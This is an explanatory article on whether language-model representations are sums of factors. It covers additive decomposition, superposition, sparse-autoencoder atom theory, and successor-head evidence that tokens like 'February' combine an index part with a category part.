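# Compositional and factored linear representations inside language models

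## What it means for a representation to be a sum of factors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers that is often a few thousand long. Each layer updates these vectors, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. A linear representation is compositional, or factored, if the vector for a concept is a sum of parts that also appear in the vectors for other concepts. For example, the vector for "February" would share one part with the vector for "Tuesday", because each is second in its sequence, and another with the vector for "October", because both are months. Researchers have found a good deal of this structure in language models, but they don't yet know how extensive it is or whether their tools identify the individual parts or only their sums.

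### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

An activation is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an output and adds it to the activation. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. This addition does not by itself mean that the model represents concepts additively, because each layer's output is a nonlinear function of the total so far.

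The idea that directions in this space represent meaning is older than the transformer. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied word vectors, which stay the same whatever a word's context, and found that a relation between words tends to appear as a constant offset between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". They correctly answered almost 40 per cent of their syntactic analogy questions with this method. Its accuracy depends heavily on the questions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75 per cent on analogy tests but fell below 30 per cent on a larger benchmark.

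Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the general idea the form that most later work cites, the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is, loosely, any property of the input that the network keeps track of. Each feature has a direction W, and when several features are present with strengths x, the network holds the weighted sum:

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

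Only this last step has to be linear. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the formula, later noted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it combines two claims. The first is that every feature is a single direction, and the second is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. The first claim fails for days of the week, which several language models represent as a circle in two dimensions. Factoring relies on the second claim, which can still hold. Lee and colleagues also criticize how people usually use the hypothesis, because "all features are directions" is false and "some features are directions" is nearly impossible to refute. They propose that each claim specify its model, layer, feature and dataset.

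A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read one property from activations, such as whether a noun is plural. A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs to change what it writes. An interchange intervention replaces part of one input's activation with the same part from another input to test whether the output changes as the researcher predicted. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on a given input, is called a latent.

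A concept's probe and its steering vector need not point in the same direction, though people often speak of "the" direction for a concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the direction along which a network writes a feature from the direction along which one reads it. Suppose a network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). A probe along (1, −1) scores 1 on "cat" and 0 on "happy", while a probe along (0, 1) does the reverse. Each probe can read its feature without interference because it is orthogonal to the other feature's writing direction, even though the two writing directions overlap. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the same point in terms of coordinates. Probes and steering vectors have the same number of entries, but they are different kinds of object because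 they transform differently. If a matrix A changes the coordinates of the activation space, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become the inverse transpose of A times w to give the same readings.

### The additive model

Now take a set of concepts that differ along two variables. Each variable is a factor, and each of its settings is a factor value: "first" and "second" are values of the factor *order*, "month" and "weekday" values of the factor *category*. Write v(i, j) for the vector of the concept with order i and category j. Then

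v(i, j) = μ + α(i) + β(j) + γ(i, j)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. The effect of order i, α(i), is the mean of all vectors with order i, whatever their category, minus μ. The effect of category j, β(j), is likewise the mean of all vectors with category j, whatever their order, minus μ. The interaction residual, γ(i, j), is whatever remains. Statisticians call this method two-way analysis of variance.

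A representation is additive if the vector for each combination of factor values equals a constant plus one vector per factor value, plus a remainder γ that is zero or close to zero. Any vectors satisfy this equation if γ can be any size, so the empirical claim is that γ is small.

Four invented two-dimensional vectors illustrate the procedure: January is (1, 3), February is (3, 3), Monday is (1, 0) and Tuesday is (3, 0). Their overall mean is (2, 1.5). January and Monday, the two "firsts", average to (1, 1.5), so the effect of "first" is (−1, 0). Similarly, the effect of "second" is (1, 0). The months average to (2, 3), so the effect of "month" is (0, 1.5) and that of "weekday" is (0, −1.5). For February, the mean and the two effects add up to (2, 1.5) + (1, 0) + (0, 1.5) = (3, 3), which is its original vector. The sums for the other three are also exact. The four points form a parallelogram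 because the step from first to second is the same for months as for weekdays. The king-and-queen arithmetic has the same structure, with gender and royalty as the factors instead of order and category.

If Tuesday moves to (4, 0), the four points no longer form a parallelogram. The mean shifts to (2.25, 1.5), the effect of "second" becomes (1.25, 0), and the effect of "month" becomes (−0.25, 1.5). Adding a word's effects to the mean no longer gives its exact position for any of the four words.

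| Word | Vector | Additive fit | Interaction residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | (1, 3) | (0.75, 3) | (0.25, 0) |
| February | (3, 3) | (3.25, 3) | (−0.25, 0) |
| Monday | (1, 0) | (1.25, 0) | (−0.25, 0) |
| Tuesday | (4, 0) | (3.75, 0) | (0.25, 0) |

The squared residuals add up to 0.25, and the squared distances of the four vectors from their mean add up to 15.75. R-squared, the share of the variation that the additive part accounts for, is therefore 1 − 0.25/15.75, or about 0.98.

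That figure overstates how well the model fits. Only one word moved, by a full unit, but the averaging spread that error over all four words, a quarter of a unit each. If we leave Tuesday out of the fit and predict it from the others, as February + Monday − January, we get (3, 0), which is a full unit off. Predicting a pairing left out of the fit, called a held-out combination, is a harder test than R-squared. Small tables are also easy to fit. Four random vectors give an R-squared of two thirds on average, because the additive part includes two of the three independent differences among them.

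In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) studied the text vectors of models that match images with captions, and proved that averaging gives the closest additive approximation in the least-squares sense. They call the resulting effects "ideal words" and proved that they are unique if the effects for each factor must sum to zero. Without that condition, one could add any vector to both "first" and "second", subtract it from both "month" and "weekday", and leave every total unchanged. The condition also makes each effect relative to the others for the same factor. The vector for "month" means "month compared with the other categories in this table", and it changes if someone adds musical notes to the table.

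Their other result is that a fully additive table with n₁ values of one factor and n₂ of the other spans at most 1 + (n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1) dimensions. For sixty words, each appearing in four grammatical classes, the limit is 63 dimensions, while unrestricted vectors could span 240. Additivity is therefore a much stronger claim for a large table than for a two-by-two table.

Interactions can arise when a phrase means something its parts don't suggest. Trager and colleagues give an example that combines three colours with "bike" and "house". Most of the resulting phrases mean what their parts suggest, but "green house" may mean a building for growing plants.

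### How large the interaction is in real models

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, fitted this equation to six pretrained transformers. Their factors were the word and its grammatical class, for words such as "walk" that occur both as noun and as verb. Averages over a dozen or two sentences are noisy, and squared noise looks like interaction, so they split the occurrences into two halves, estimated each component on both, and counted only what the halves agreed on. The word effect accounted for 66 to 85 per cent of the structure, the shared noun-verb effect for 4 to 8 per cent, and the interaction for 10 to 25 per cent. The interaction was almost absent at the input and grew with depth.

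So most of the representation was additive, but a sizeable part was not. After Houghton and colleagues removed the word effect and the shared noun-verb direction, a probe could still tell noun uses from verb uses of the same word more than 90 per cent of the time on average in the larger of their models from each family, against 50 per cent by chance. The difference between a word's noun and verb uses is therefore partly specific to that word. Some interaction may also come from the networks rather than the language, since small nonlinear networks that they trained on an artificial language with no interaction often developed a little anyway.

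Results vary for other pairs of factors. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split activations into a mean, an effect of the token's position, an effect of the text it belongs to, and a residual. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the position and text effects were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.05. In Meta's Llama 2, the cosine ranged from 0.19 to 0.32, depending on the texts. Effects can add without being at right angles, though right angles make them easier to separate. The relevant measure for additivity is the interaction's share of the variation between combinations, which *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses to test whether the effects of a task and of the current token add.

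A small γ can still matter to the model's performance. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts in which an event runs from one month to another, and the model must find the month that is the same distance after a third. They varied the three months independently and split the last token's activation into a mean, three single-month effects and all the interactions. Around layers 15 to 17 of 32, deleting the interaction of the first two months, which depends on the gap between them, cut accuracy sharply. A little deeper, they removed every single-month effect and kept only the mean and the three-way interaction, and the model did better than it did without any intervention. This makes sense because the answer depends on the three months jointly, and a model that computes anything from two factors has to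 form an interaction between them somewhere.

### Composition and superposition

An additive code is one of several ways to use a limited number of dimensions. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described the most straightforward scheme, a local representation, in which each entity has its own computing unit. Most other schemes are called "distributed". Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argued that this word covers two different strategies, composition and superposition, and illustrated the difference with coloured shapes borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, making sixteen possible objects, and each unit is either on or off.

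The local code uses sixteen units, one for each pair. Each unit is a conjunction feature that stands for a whole pair, such as "red triangle", and no unit stands for "red" alone. A linear probe for "red" would still succeed, which is one reason to be careful with probes. The code is wasteful but flexible. It can show a red circle and a blue square together by switching on two units, and the next layer can pick out any set of objects.

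If each colour and each shape has its own unit instead, eight units are enough, and every object switches on two of them. This is composition, and the vectors fit the additive model exactly. Its main advantage is that whatever the next layer learns about green applies to every green shape, including pairings that never appeared in training.

A factored code has two limitations because it adds the representations of its factors. First, when two objects are present, it doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape, which would require binding. A red circle with a blue square activates red, blue, circle and square, and so does a red square with a blue circle. Second, a linear readout can't select some combinations of factors. Suppose a unit should respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. The readout scores each object by adding a colour score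 and a shape score, so the wanted pair and the unwanted pair both total black + circle + white + triangle. No threshold can therefore have both wanted objects above it and both unwanted ones below. This selection is easy with a local code, but it requires a nonzero interaction term γ, which is zero in the additive model.

The dense code needs only four units, because four on-off units have sixteen patterns, one for each object. This is an extreme case of superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Here the features are again the sixteen conjunctions. In general, a linear readout cannot find "red" in the dense code, and two objects at once produce an ambiguous pattern.

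The additive model's fit distinguishes the compositional code from the other two codes, but not those two from each other. The R-squared is 1 for the eight-unit compositional code, 0.4 for the local code, and 0.4 on average for a dense code with randomly assigned patterns.

Composition and superposition compete for the same activation patterns. With d on-off units, there are 2ᵈ possible patterns. If m features can occur in any combination, the units must distinguish 2ᵐ combinations, so m cannot exceed d. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the units can represent up to 2ᵈ features, though decoding them requires a nonlinear step. Olah describes composition and superposition as two ways of allocating the same exponentially large volume.

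Real features fall in between, since most are absent from most text and many exclude one another. Combinations that never occur leave patterns free for other features. Another of Thorpe's codes uses this by having units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. The colours overlap with other colours and the shapes with other shapes, but colour and shape still add. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar shift when they trained small networks to compress a longer list of features into a few dimensions and then restore it. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them along overlapping directions, except for purely linear networks, which never did so.

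Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions are needed to represent features whose values vary continuously. Let m be the total number of features and k the most that are ever active at once. For linear probes to read every feature to a fixed accuracy, the number of dimensions must grow roughly as k² log m. A probe for one feature picks up a little interference from each other active feature, so to keep the total below some ε, each overlap has to stay below about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, so d has to grow with k². Doubling the total number of features therefore increases the required dimensions only slightly, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples them.

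Describing an object by its colour and its shape activates two features from a short list, while describing it by a conjunction of the two activates one feature from a long list. By that formula, the long list needs fewer dimensions, but the formula allows for any k features to be active at once, and factor values that exclude one another may need fewer dimensions than it gives. Conjunctions therefore tend to save space, while factors help a model generalise to new pairings. Counting dimensions cannot determine which of these advantages matters more in a given model.

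### Three views of the structure

There are three main views of what the parts of a representation are. On the flat-list view, an activation is a weighted sum of a few entries from one very long list of features, and nothing in the list marks "first" and "second" as settings of the same variable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop this view into a formal theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. The sum-of-factors view groups the entries into variables and takes one value from each. On the third view, a model binds roles, which are structural slots such as "subject", to fillers, the content that occupies them. This view responds to the binding problem, which is that a plain sum gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector. In its classic form, the tensor product representation (TPR), the model takes the outer product of each role vector with its filler vector and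 sums the results. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) starts from the plain sum and considers how such relational mechanisms would affect the search for features. The views are hard to tell apart on simple data, because a sum of factors is also a flat list with some grouping, and a role-filler sum looks like a sum of factors as long as each filler keeps to one role. They differ on three questions: whether a method such as the sparse autoencoder finds the factors or only their conjunctions, whether steering vectors for several factors keep their separate effects when added together, and what test could show that a model uses the factors a researcher has fitted to it.

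## The view that features form a flat list

The flat-list view holds that an activation is a sum of a few features with no further structure among them. The best argument for it is mathematical. Under certain conditions, there is only one short description of this kind, if one exists, so the list would be a fact about the model rather than a product of the tool that found it. Peng and colleagues proved several versions of this result and tested their implications on sparse autoencoders.

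### The postulate

Let x be a text and f(x) the vector that a model computes for it. The postulate is that

f(x) = Az(x)

where A is a matrix with M columns, each giving the direction of one feature, and z(x) is a list of M strengths, none of them negative. This is the linear representation hypothesis with two conditions added.

One condition is sparsity, which means that at most K of the strengths are above zero for any text. The other is recoverability, which means that the activation must determine the strengths. This is impossible for arbitrary strengths, because M is much larger than the number of dimensions, but it is possible for sparse ones. If two different sparse lists gave the same activation, A would map their difference, which has at most 2K nonzero entries, to zero. Peng and colleagues rule this out by requiring ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where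 γ is a fixed positive number.

A model could have features that fit the postulate even if no linear probe can read them cleanly. Garg and colleagues note that linear probes need roughly K² dimensions, while a classical result shows that a nonlinear method can recover the strengths exactly from about K log(M/K) dimensions.

### Why parts should win over combinations

A and z form a dictionary. M is its size, and K, the most features it uses on any input, is its description length. The first theorem compares this dictionary with every alternative that reproduces the same activations exactly and meets its own recoverability condition. If every combination of K features occurs, in varying strengths, then no alternative has a shorter description length, and any alternative with fewer entries must use at least 2K features on some input. An alternative with the same size and description length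 is the same dictionary in a different order. Peng and colleagues call the original dictionary's features atoms.

Each set of K atoms spans a subspace. If the activations fill that subspace, another dictionary of the same size and description length must have K entries that span it too. Two sets of atoms that have only "tree" in common span subspaces that meet in a single line, the direction of "tree". The other dictionary's corresponding subspaces meet in the same line, so one of its entries must point along it.

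Peng and colleagues illustrate the pressure towards atoms with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk through the window every day. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree", which describes the view with one entry and one word. Strengths can't be negative, so they can't subtract the sidewalk to describe a tree on its own. They need a second entry, "nosidewalk", and have to call the tree a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary now has two entries, as many as "tree" and "sidewalk" would take, but describing a tree takes two words instead of one. The combined word saves space only if the tree and the sidewalk rarely appear separately.

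A real sparse autoencoder has fewer entries than the full list and reproduces activations only approximately. The second theorem, called the recovery principle, covers this case. If the atoms are ranked from most to least common, T(m) is the summed frequency of all atoms after the m-th. The theorem applies to a dictionary with m entries and the right description length, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Such a dictionary contains a close approximation of every atom whose frequency is above some constant times T(m). As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the theorem covers more of the list, starting with the most common atoms.

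The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be in a dictionary of size m grows as √m, so quadrupling the dictionary only about doubles that number. In simulations with known atoms, sparse autoencoders recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches a near-optimal dictionary. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui et al. derived a closed-form solution for these networks and concluded that they generally don't fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

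### Three tests

Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, usually for search. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7.

If the recovery principle holds, many latents in a small autoencoder should reappear in all larger ones. At 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of the Gemini latents and 69.4 per cent of the Nemotron latents had a match in each of the five larger autoencoders. At 32,768 latents, the figures fell to 48.5 and 38.9 per cent, even though only two larger autoencoders remained to match. Some decline is expected because larger autoencoders contain rarer features, and the rarer latents did persist less often. But much of the decline may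 be unrelated to size. Retraining the Gemini autoencoders from a different random seed produced matches for 87 per cent of latents at 4,096 and only 54.5 per cent at 32,768.

The theory also implies that autoencoders trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. When autoencoders from five training sets were compared in pairs, 26 to 59 per cent of latents matched. For principal components, the directions along which a dataset varies most, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually near zero. Principal components are a weak baseline, because they must be at right angles to one another and depend heavily on the dataset. Some of the training sets also overlapped.

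A conference version, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also predicts that different embedding models share features. Peng and colleagues correlated the activations of latents in the largest Gemini and Nemotron autoencoders across texts, and found about 11,000 matches at a correlation of 0.7, or 8 per cent of the latents.

Their third test concerns feature splitting, which many researchers take as evidence against a fixed list. As an autoencoder grows, a broad latent often disappears and several narrower ones replace it. If the atomic theory is right, the broad latent should return as the autoencoder keeps growing. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog". If the autoencoder has one latent for them, the best choice is a blend of all three. If it has two, the best choice is "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", so no single latent responds to all pets. If it has three,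 each atom can have its own latent, including "pet".

Words beginning with "a" followed this pattern in the Gemini autoencoders. At 512 latents, a single latent activated on at least 88 per cent of the words in each of four groups: "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048, the best latent for "a" activated on every "ah" word but on only 24 to 39 per cent of the words in each other group, and those groups had their own latents. At 131,072, one latent again activated on at least 93 per cent of the words in every group. Single latents identified word prefixes, places and biological groups best at the two largest sizes, at every level of each hierarchy.

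However, the larger autoencoders could also use more latents at once, 128 compared with 32 for the smallest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at the smaller sizes too, the dip disappeared. The broad latent may have vanished because too few latents could be active, rather than because the dictionary was too small. Both explanations are compatible with the theory, which assumes that the researcher has chosen the right K, although nobody knows the right K for a real model.

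### What a match shows

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But an equal mixture of two atoms at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so "sidewalktree" would count as a match for "tree". The persistence figures show that dictionaries of different sizes have a lot in common, but don't distinguish atoms from mixtures of two atoms.

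Two latents with the same direction may not respond to the same texts, either. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that two latents can point the same way and never be active together, or be at right angles and always rise and fall together, even when both autoencoders reconstruct every activation exactly. But Peng and colleagues found agreement in activations as well as directions. When they repeated their persistence test with activations, 59.7 per cent of the Gemini latents and 66.4 per cent of the Nemotron latents passed at 4,096.

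Stability across seeds is an imperfect sign that a latent is an atom. Lim, Dasari and Flint (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with many close neighbours are more likely to reappear under a new seed than isolated ones. This may be partly because a crowded region offers more chances of a match. Peng and colleagues interpret clusters of similar directions as mixtures that share an atom. If they are right, some of the most stable latents may be mixtures rather than atoms, which would be awkward for the atomic theory.

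### When some combinations never occur

The uniqueness theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur together in some text. The values of a factor don't meet this condition because, for example, a date can't be in both January and February. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any list that contains mutually exclusive values.

This matters less than it might seem, because the recovery principle needs each atom to appear reasonably often without any given other atom, not every combination to occur. January, for example, always appears without February. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) had already proved uniqueness under a similar condition, that each atom is the only one shared by all the observed combinations containing it. Coloured shapes satisfy this, since a red circle, a red square and a red triangle share only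 "red". Peng and colleagues found twelve latents related to months in their largest Gemini autoencoder. The activations of these latents on the 366 dates of the year were enough to reproduce the circular arrangement that the full vectors show.

The requirement that strengths vary is a bigger problem for factors. For four colours and four shapes, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires more than 28 examples of each pairing, all in different proportions. If "red" and "circle" are simply on or off, each pairing gives only one vector. Sixteen conjunction features, one for each coloured shape, can then reproduce every activation using one feature at a time, while separate colours and shapes need two, so the conjunctions give the shorter description by the theory's measure. Even the colour and shape directions are not unique, since adding a constant vector to every colour and subtracting it from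 every shape leaves the activations unchanged. The argument for parts over combinations therefore depends on whether the strengths of different factors vary separately inside a model, which none of the three tests measures.

Another difficulty arises if "month" is an atom in its own right, since "January" then never appears without it. The third theorem covers hierarchies like this, provided exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. It shows that a large enough dictionary recovers when the parent and each child are active, but it doesn't fix the child's direction. If a is the parent's direction with strength s, and b the child's with strength t, then for any λ of zero or more

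sa + tb = (s + λt)a + t(b − λa)

The right-hand side uses the same number of features, and they are active on the same texts. An autoencoder could therefore learn a "January" direction with some amount of "month" subtracted from it, and we could not tell how much from the activations alone.

### From embeddings to language models

A language model's residual stream, unlike an embedding, has to support predicting the next token, so the results for embeddings may not carry over. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

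The closest evidence so far comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream, varying the random seed but not the training data. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Around half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a tenth in almost none. The stable share collapsed when they used a GPT-2 with random weights, so the stability reflects something the model learned. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that over 99.8 per cent of the atoms found in language models meet its conditions for a unique sparse representation, compared with 68.2 per cent of the features from earlier autoencoders. Meeting those conditions makes a unique answer possible, but it doesn't show that another training run would find the same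 atoms.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 changed individually from seed to seed, but together they occupied much the same lower-dimensional subspace each time, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 32-dimensional artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. The 80 were recovered almost every time, but the 20 only about a quarter of the time.

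The recoverability condition is a problem for a flat list if related concepts share a few dimensions, as the days of the week seem to when they form a circle. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so they violate the condition whenever K is at least 2. Peng and colleagues suggest that such circles can come from the pattern of strengths rather than the directions, as with their twelve latents for the months. If so, the postulate could still hold for any concepts whose directions also differ outside the plane.

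Even a complete and correct list of atoms would not show which of them are values of the same factor. Peng and colleagues chose the month latents by inspecting them. They extracted some other structure automatically by looking for latents that are usually active whenever a narrower one is, which gave 114,762 parent-child pairs, including "Music" with "Jazz" and "Jazz" with "John Coltrane". Finding the values of a factor is harder because, although "January" and "February" exclude each other, so do many unrelated features that never happen to appear in the same text. The postulate also doesn't require "February" and "Tuesday" to have anything in common, since it can hold whether "February" is a single atom or the sum of "second" and "month".

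## Ordinal value plus category in numbers, days and months

The idea that "February" contains one part for "second" and another for "month" comes from research on how language models count upwards. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) studied attention heads, the transformer components that pass information between tokens. It found that some heads turn a token into the next item of its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". These successor heads appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

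The test for successor heads used eight kinds of sequence: numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals, days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. A head qualified if it favoured the correct next item over every other item of the same sequence for more than half of the tokens. In each of 64 ordinary-text prompts that contained numbered lists, the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B contributed more to the correct next number than any other head.

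A head may be able to increment so many kinds of token because their vectors share a format. Gould and colleagues proposed that each vector is the sum of an index vector, which gives the token's position in its sequence, and a domain vector, which identifies the sequence. This is the additive model with order and category as its factors.

### Splitting a token into index and domain

They tested the proposal on vectors taken from Pythia-1.4B after the first feed-forward layer had processed each token on its own, so each vector depends only on its token.

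The test uses two linear maps, N for the index and D for the domain, that must add up to the identity. To build "February" from "second" and "December", one applies N to the vector for "second", applies D to the vector for "December", and adds the results. Since D is the identity minus N, this gives

N·v(second) + D·v(December) = v(December) + N·(v(second) − v(December))

The difference in brackets combines a change from twelfth to second with a change from months to ordinals. If N keeps the change of index and deletes the change of domain, the right-hand side is "December" moved from twelfth to second, which is "February". Such a map exists if the vectors are exact sums and no change of index is also a change of domain.

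Gould and colleagues trained the maps on pairs of tokens so that the recombined vector would be close to the real one, decode to the right token, and produce the same successor head output as the real one. On 500 held-out pairs, every recombined vector decoded correctly. However, they held out pairs rather than tokens, so "February" could still have been the target of many other pairs in training. This makes the test easier than predicting a token that was absent from training.

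Roman numerals were a harder test because the training data didn't include them. Gould and colleagues added the index part of each numeral from I to XII to the domain part of the first item in each sequence. For example, III with "January" gave "March", and IV with "Monday" gave "Thursday". The method worked for every numeral except I, V and X, which are also letters. Combined with "1", they gave 9, 22 and 24, their positions in the alphabet. With no surrounding text, "V" could be either a numeral or a letter, so these errors are consistent with a shared index.

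The recombined vectors did worse when Gould and colleagues passed them through the successor head itself, which produced the correct next item for only 90 per cent of the held-out pairs and 12.5 per cent of the Roman numeral combinations. Some of the errors had the right index but the wrong domain. For example, VI combined with "one" gave "seventh" instead of "seven", and VI combined with "1" gave "VII" instead of "7". Gould and colleagues concluded that N probably captures slightly more than the index, including some information about the original domain that affected the head's output but not the decoder's.

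This caveat matters because the researchers trained the decoder, while the head is part of the model. Perfect decoding shows that the recombined vectors contain enough information to identify the right token, but not that the model treats them as that token.

### The last digit as a part of the index

The index itself seems to have parts. Gould and colleagues trained a small sparse autoencoder on the same vectors, mostly those of numbers. For each number, they looked for the latent whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit often shared this latent. On average, the most common latent for a digit was the one found for 58.5 per cent of the numbers ending in it. They averaged these latents over 100 training runs to get ten "mod-10 features", one per digit.

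Gould and colleagues found similar directions with a linear probe, without using an autoencoder. They trained the probe to predict the last digit of numbers from 0 to 500, and its ten directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the mod-10 features. The probe also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 words and numerals that were not in its training data, including 2 for both "February" and "twelve".

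The probe's eight failures were "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday", "V", "X" and "XV", so it got ten of the twelve months right but only four of the seven days. Probes for the natural cycles did worse, though. One trained to read numbers modulo 7 got every day wrong, and one trained to read them modulo 12 got eight months right. The index that numbers and calendar words share therefore looks more like a decimal digit than a position in a cycle.

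Gould and colleagues also used the features to change a token's index. They took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5, added the feature for 7, and passed the result through the successor head. The head's output then favoured "eighth", as it does for "seventh". When the new digit was higher than the old one, these edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months.

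Edits to a lower digit mostly failed. The head is biased towards later items in the sequence, and the features don't explain this, so the model must also use other information about order. For numbers in the twenties, an attempt to lower the digit often raised the result by ten instead. The features didn't work at all for days or letters. The vector arithmetic therefore supports a shared representation of the last digit for numbers, ordinals and, less reliably, months, but not a universal index.

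### Ordinal values that don't lie on a line

Many later studies looked at the shape that ordinal values form inside a model. The values generally don't lie on a straight line, so moving one step along a sequence doesn't always add the same vector.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar sparse autoencoder latents. In the paper, such a feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates would split it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. Days of the week nearly meet this definition, because a day's position along one axis of the circle tells you a lot about its position along the other, and most days have a nonzero value on both.

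They also showed that models use the circles. In questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", they moved the day's point to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

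Language models usually represent numbers as a set of waves. As the number increases, the activation along some directions rises and falls every two, five or ten numbers, and along others more slowly. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from three families and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They then built a probe that represents each number by a set of sine waves and fitted it to days and months, leaving out one item at a time. In all six models they tested, the probe identified six of the seven days and eleven of the twelve months. It missed only the first item on each list, even when they reversed the list, so the probe itself probably caused the error.

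Waves alone don't show that a model can use the last digit. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that every model they examined had waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, as did a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network) on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger wave of period 10, but a linear probe for the last digit worked well on the transformer and no better than chance on the LSTM.

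Their proof that this can happen uses an additive code. Suppose a network represents each number as a point on a line, at A times its last digit plus B times its remaining digits. If B is small, the numbers ending in 3 form a tight group. As B grows, the groups spread out and interleave until no linear classifier can separate them. The code is still an exact sum of two factors, so additivity alone doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can read each factor separately, and the factors also need different directions.

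Other ordinal variables vary even more in shape. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket nesting depth, code indentation, table column and number size in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Bassi and Tomar averaged the activations for each value and counted the dimensions needed to capture 90 per cent of the variation between these averages. Bracket depth and table column needed one dimension, and indentation needed two or three. Number size needed four or five, and its averages had no clear order from small to large.

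In the smaller Gemma model, bracket depth 0 had its own direction while depths 2 to 10 had nearly the same one, so much of the single dimension found for bracket depth may separate "no nesting" from "some nesting". Probes for bracket depth identified only 53 to 57 per cent of new tokens correctly. Bassi and Tomar swapped the main directions between tokens with different values, which hurt the probes' performance at least 28 times as much as swapping random directions. They point out that this shows where the information is, but not whether the model uses it to write its output.

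### Adding circles to categories

The additive model allows circles because it needs only one vector per factor value, and those vectors can form any shape. Engels and colleagues' version of the linear representation hypothesis still sums the features, but gives each one a small matrix instead of a single direction. An index that takes up six dimensions can be added to a category that takes up three.

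The objection to factoring is the number of steps in each cycle, not the number of dimensions. Suppose a model places the days and the months on circles of radius 1 in the same plane. Each day is about 51 degrees from the next, and each month is 30 degrees. The step from Monday to Tuesday is then 0.87 long, while the step from January to February is 0.52 long and points in a different direction. The four words can't form a parallelogram, so the circles don't provide a common vector for "second".

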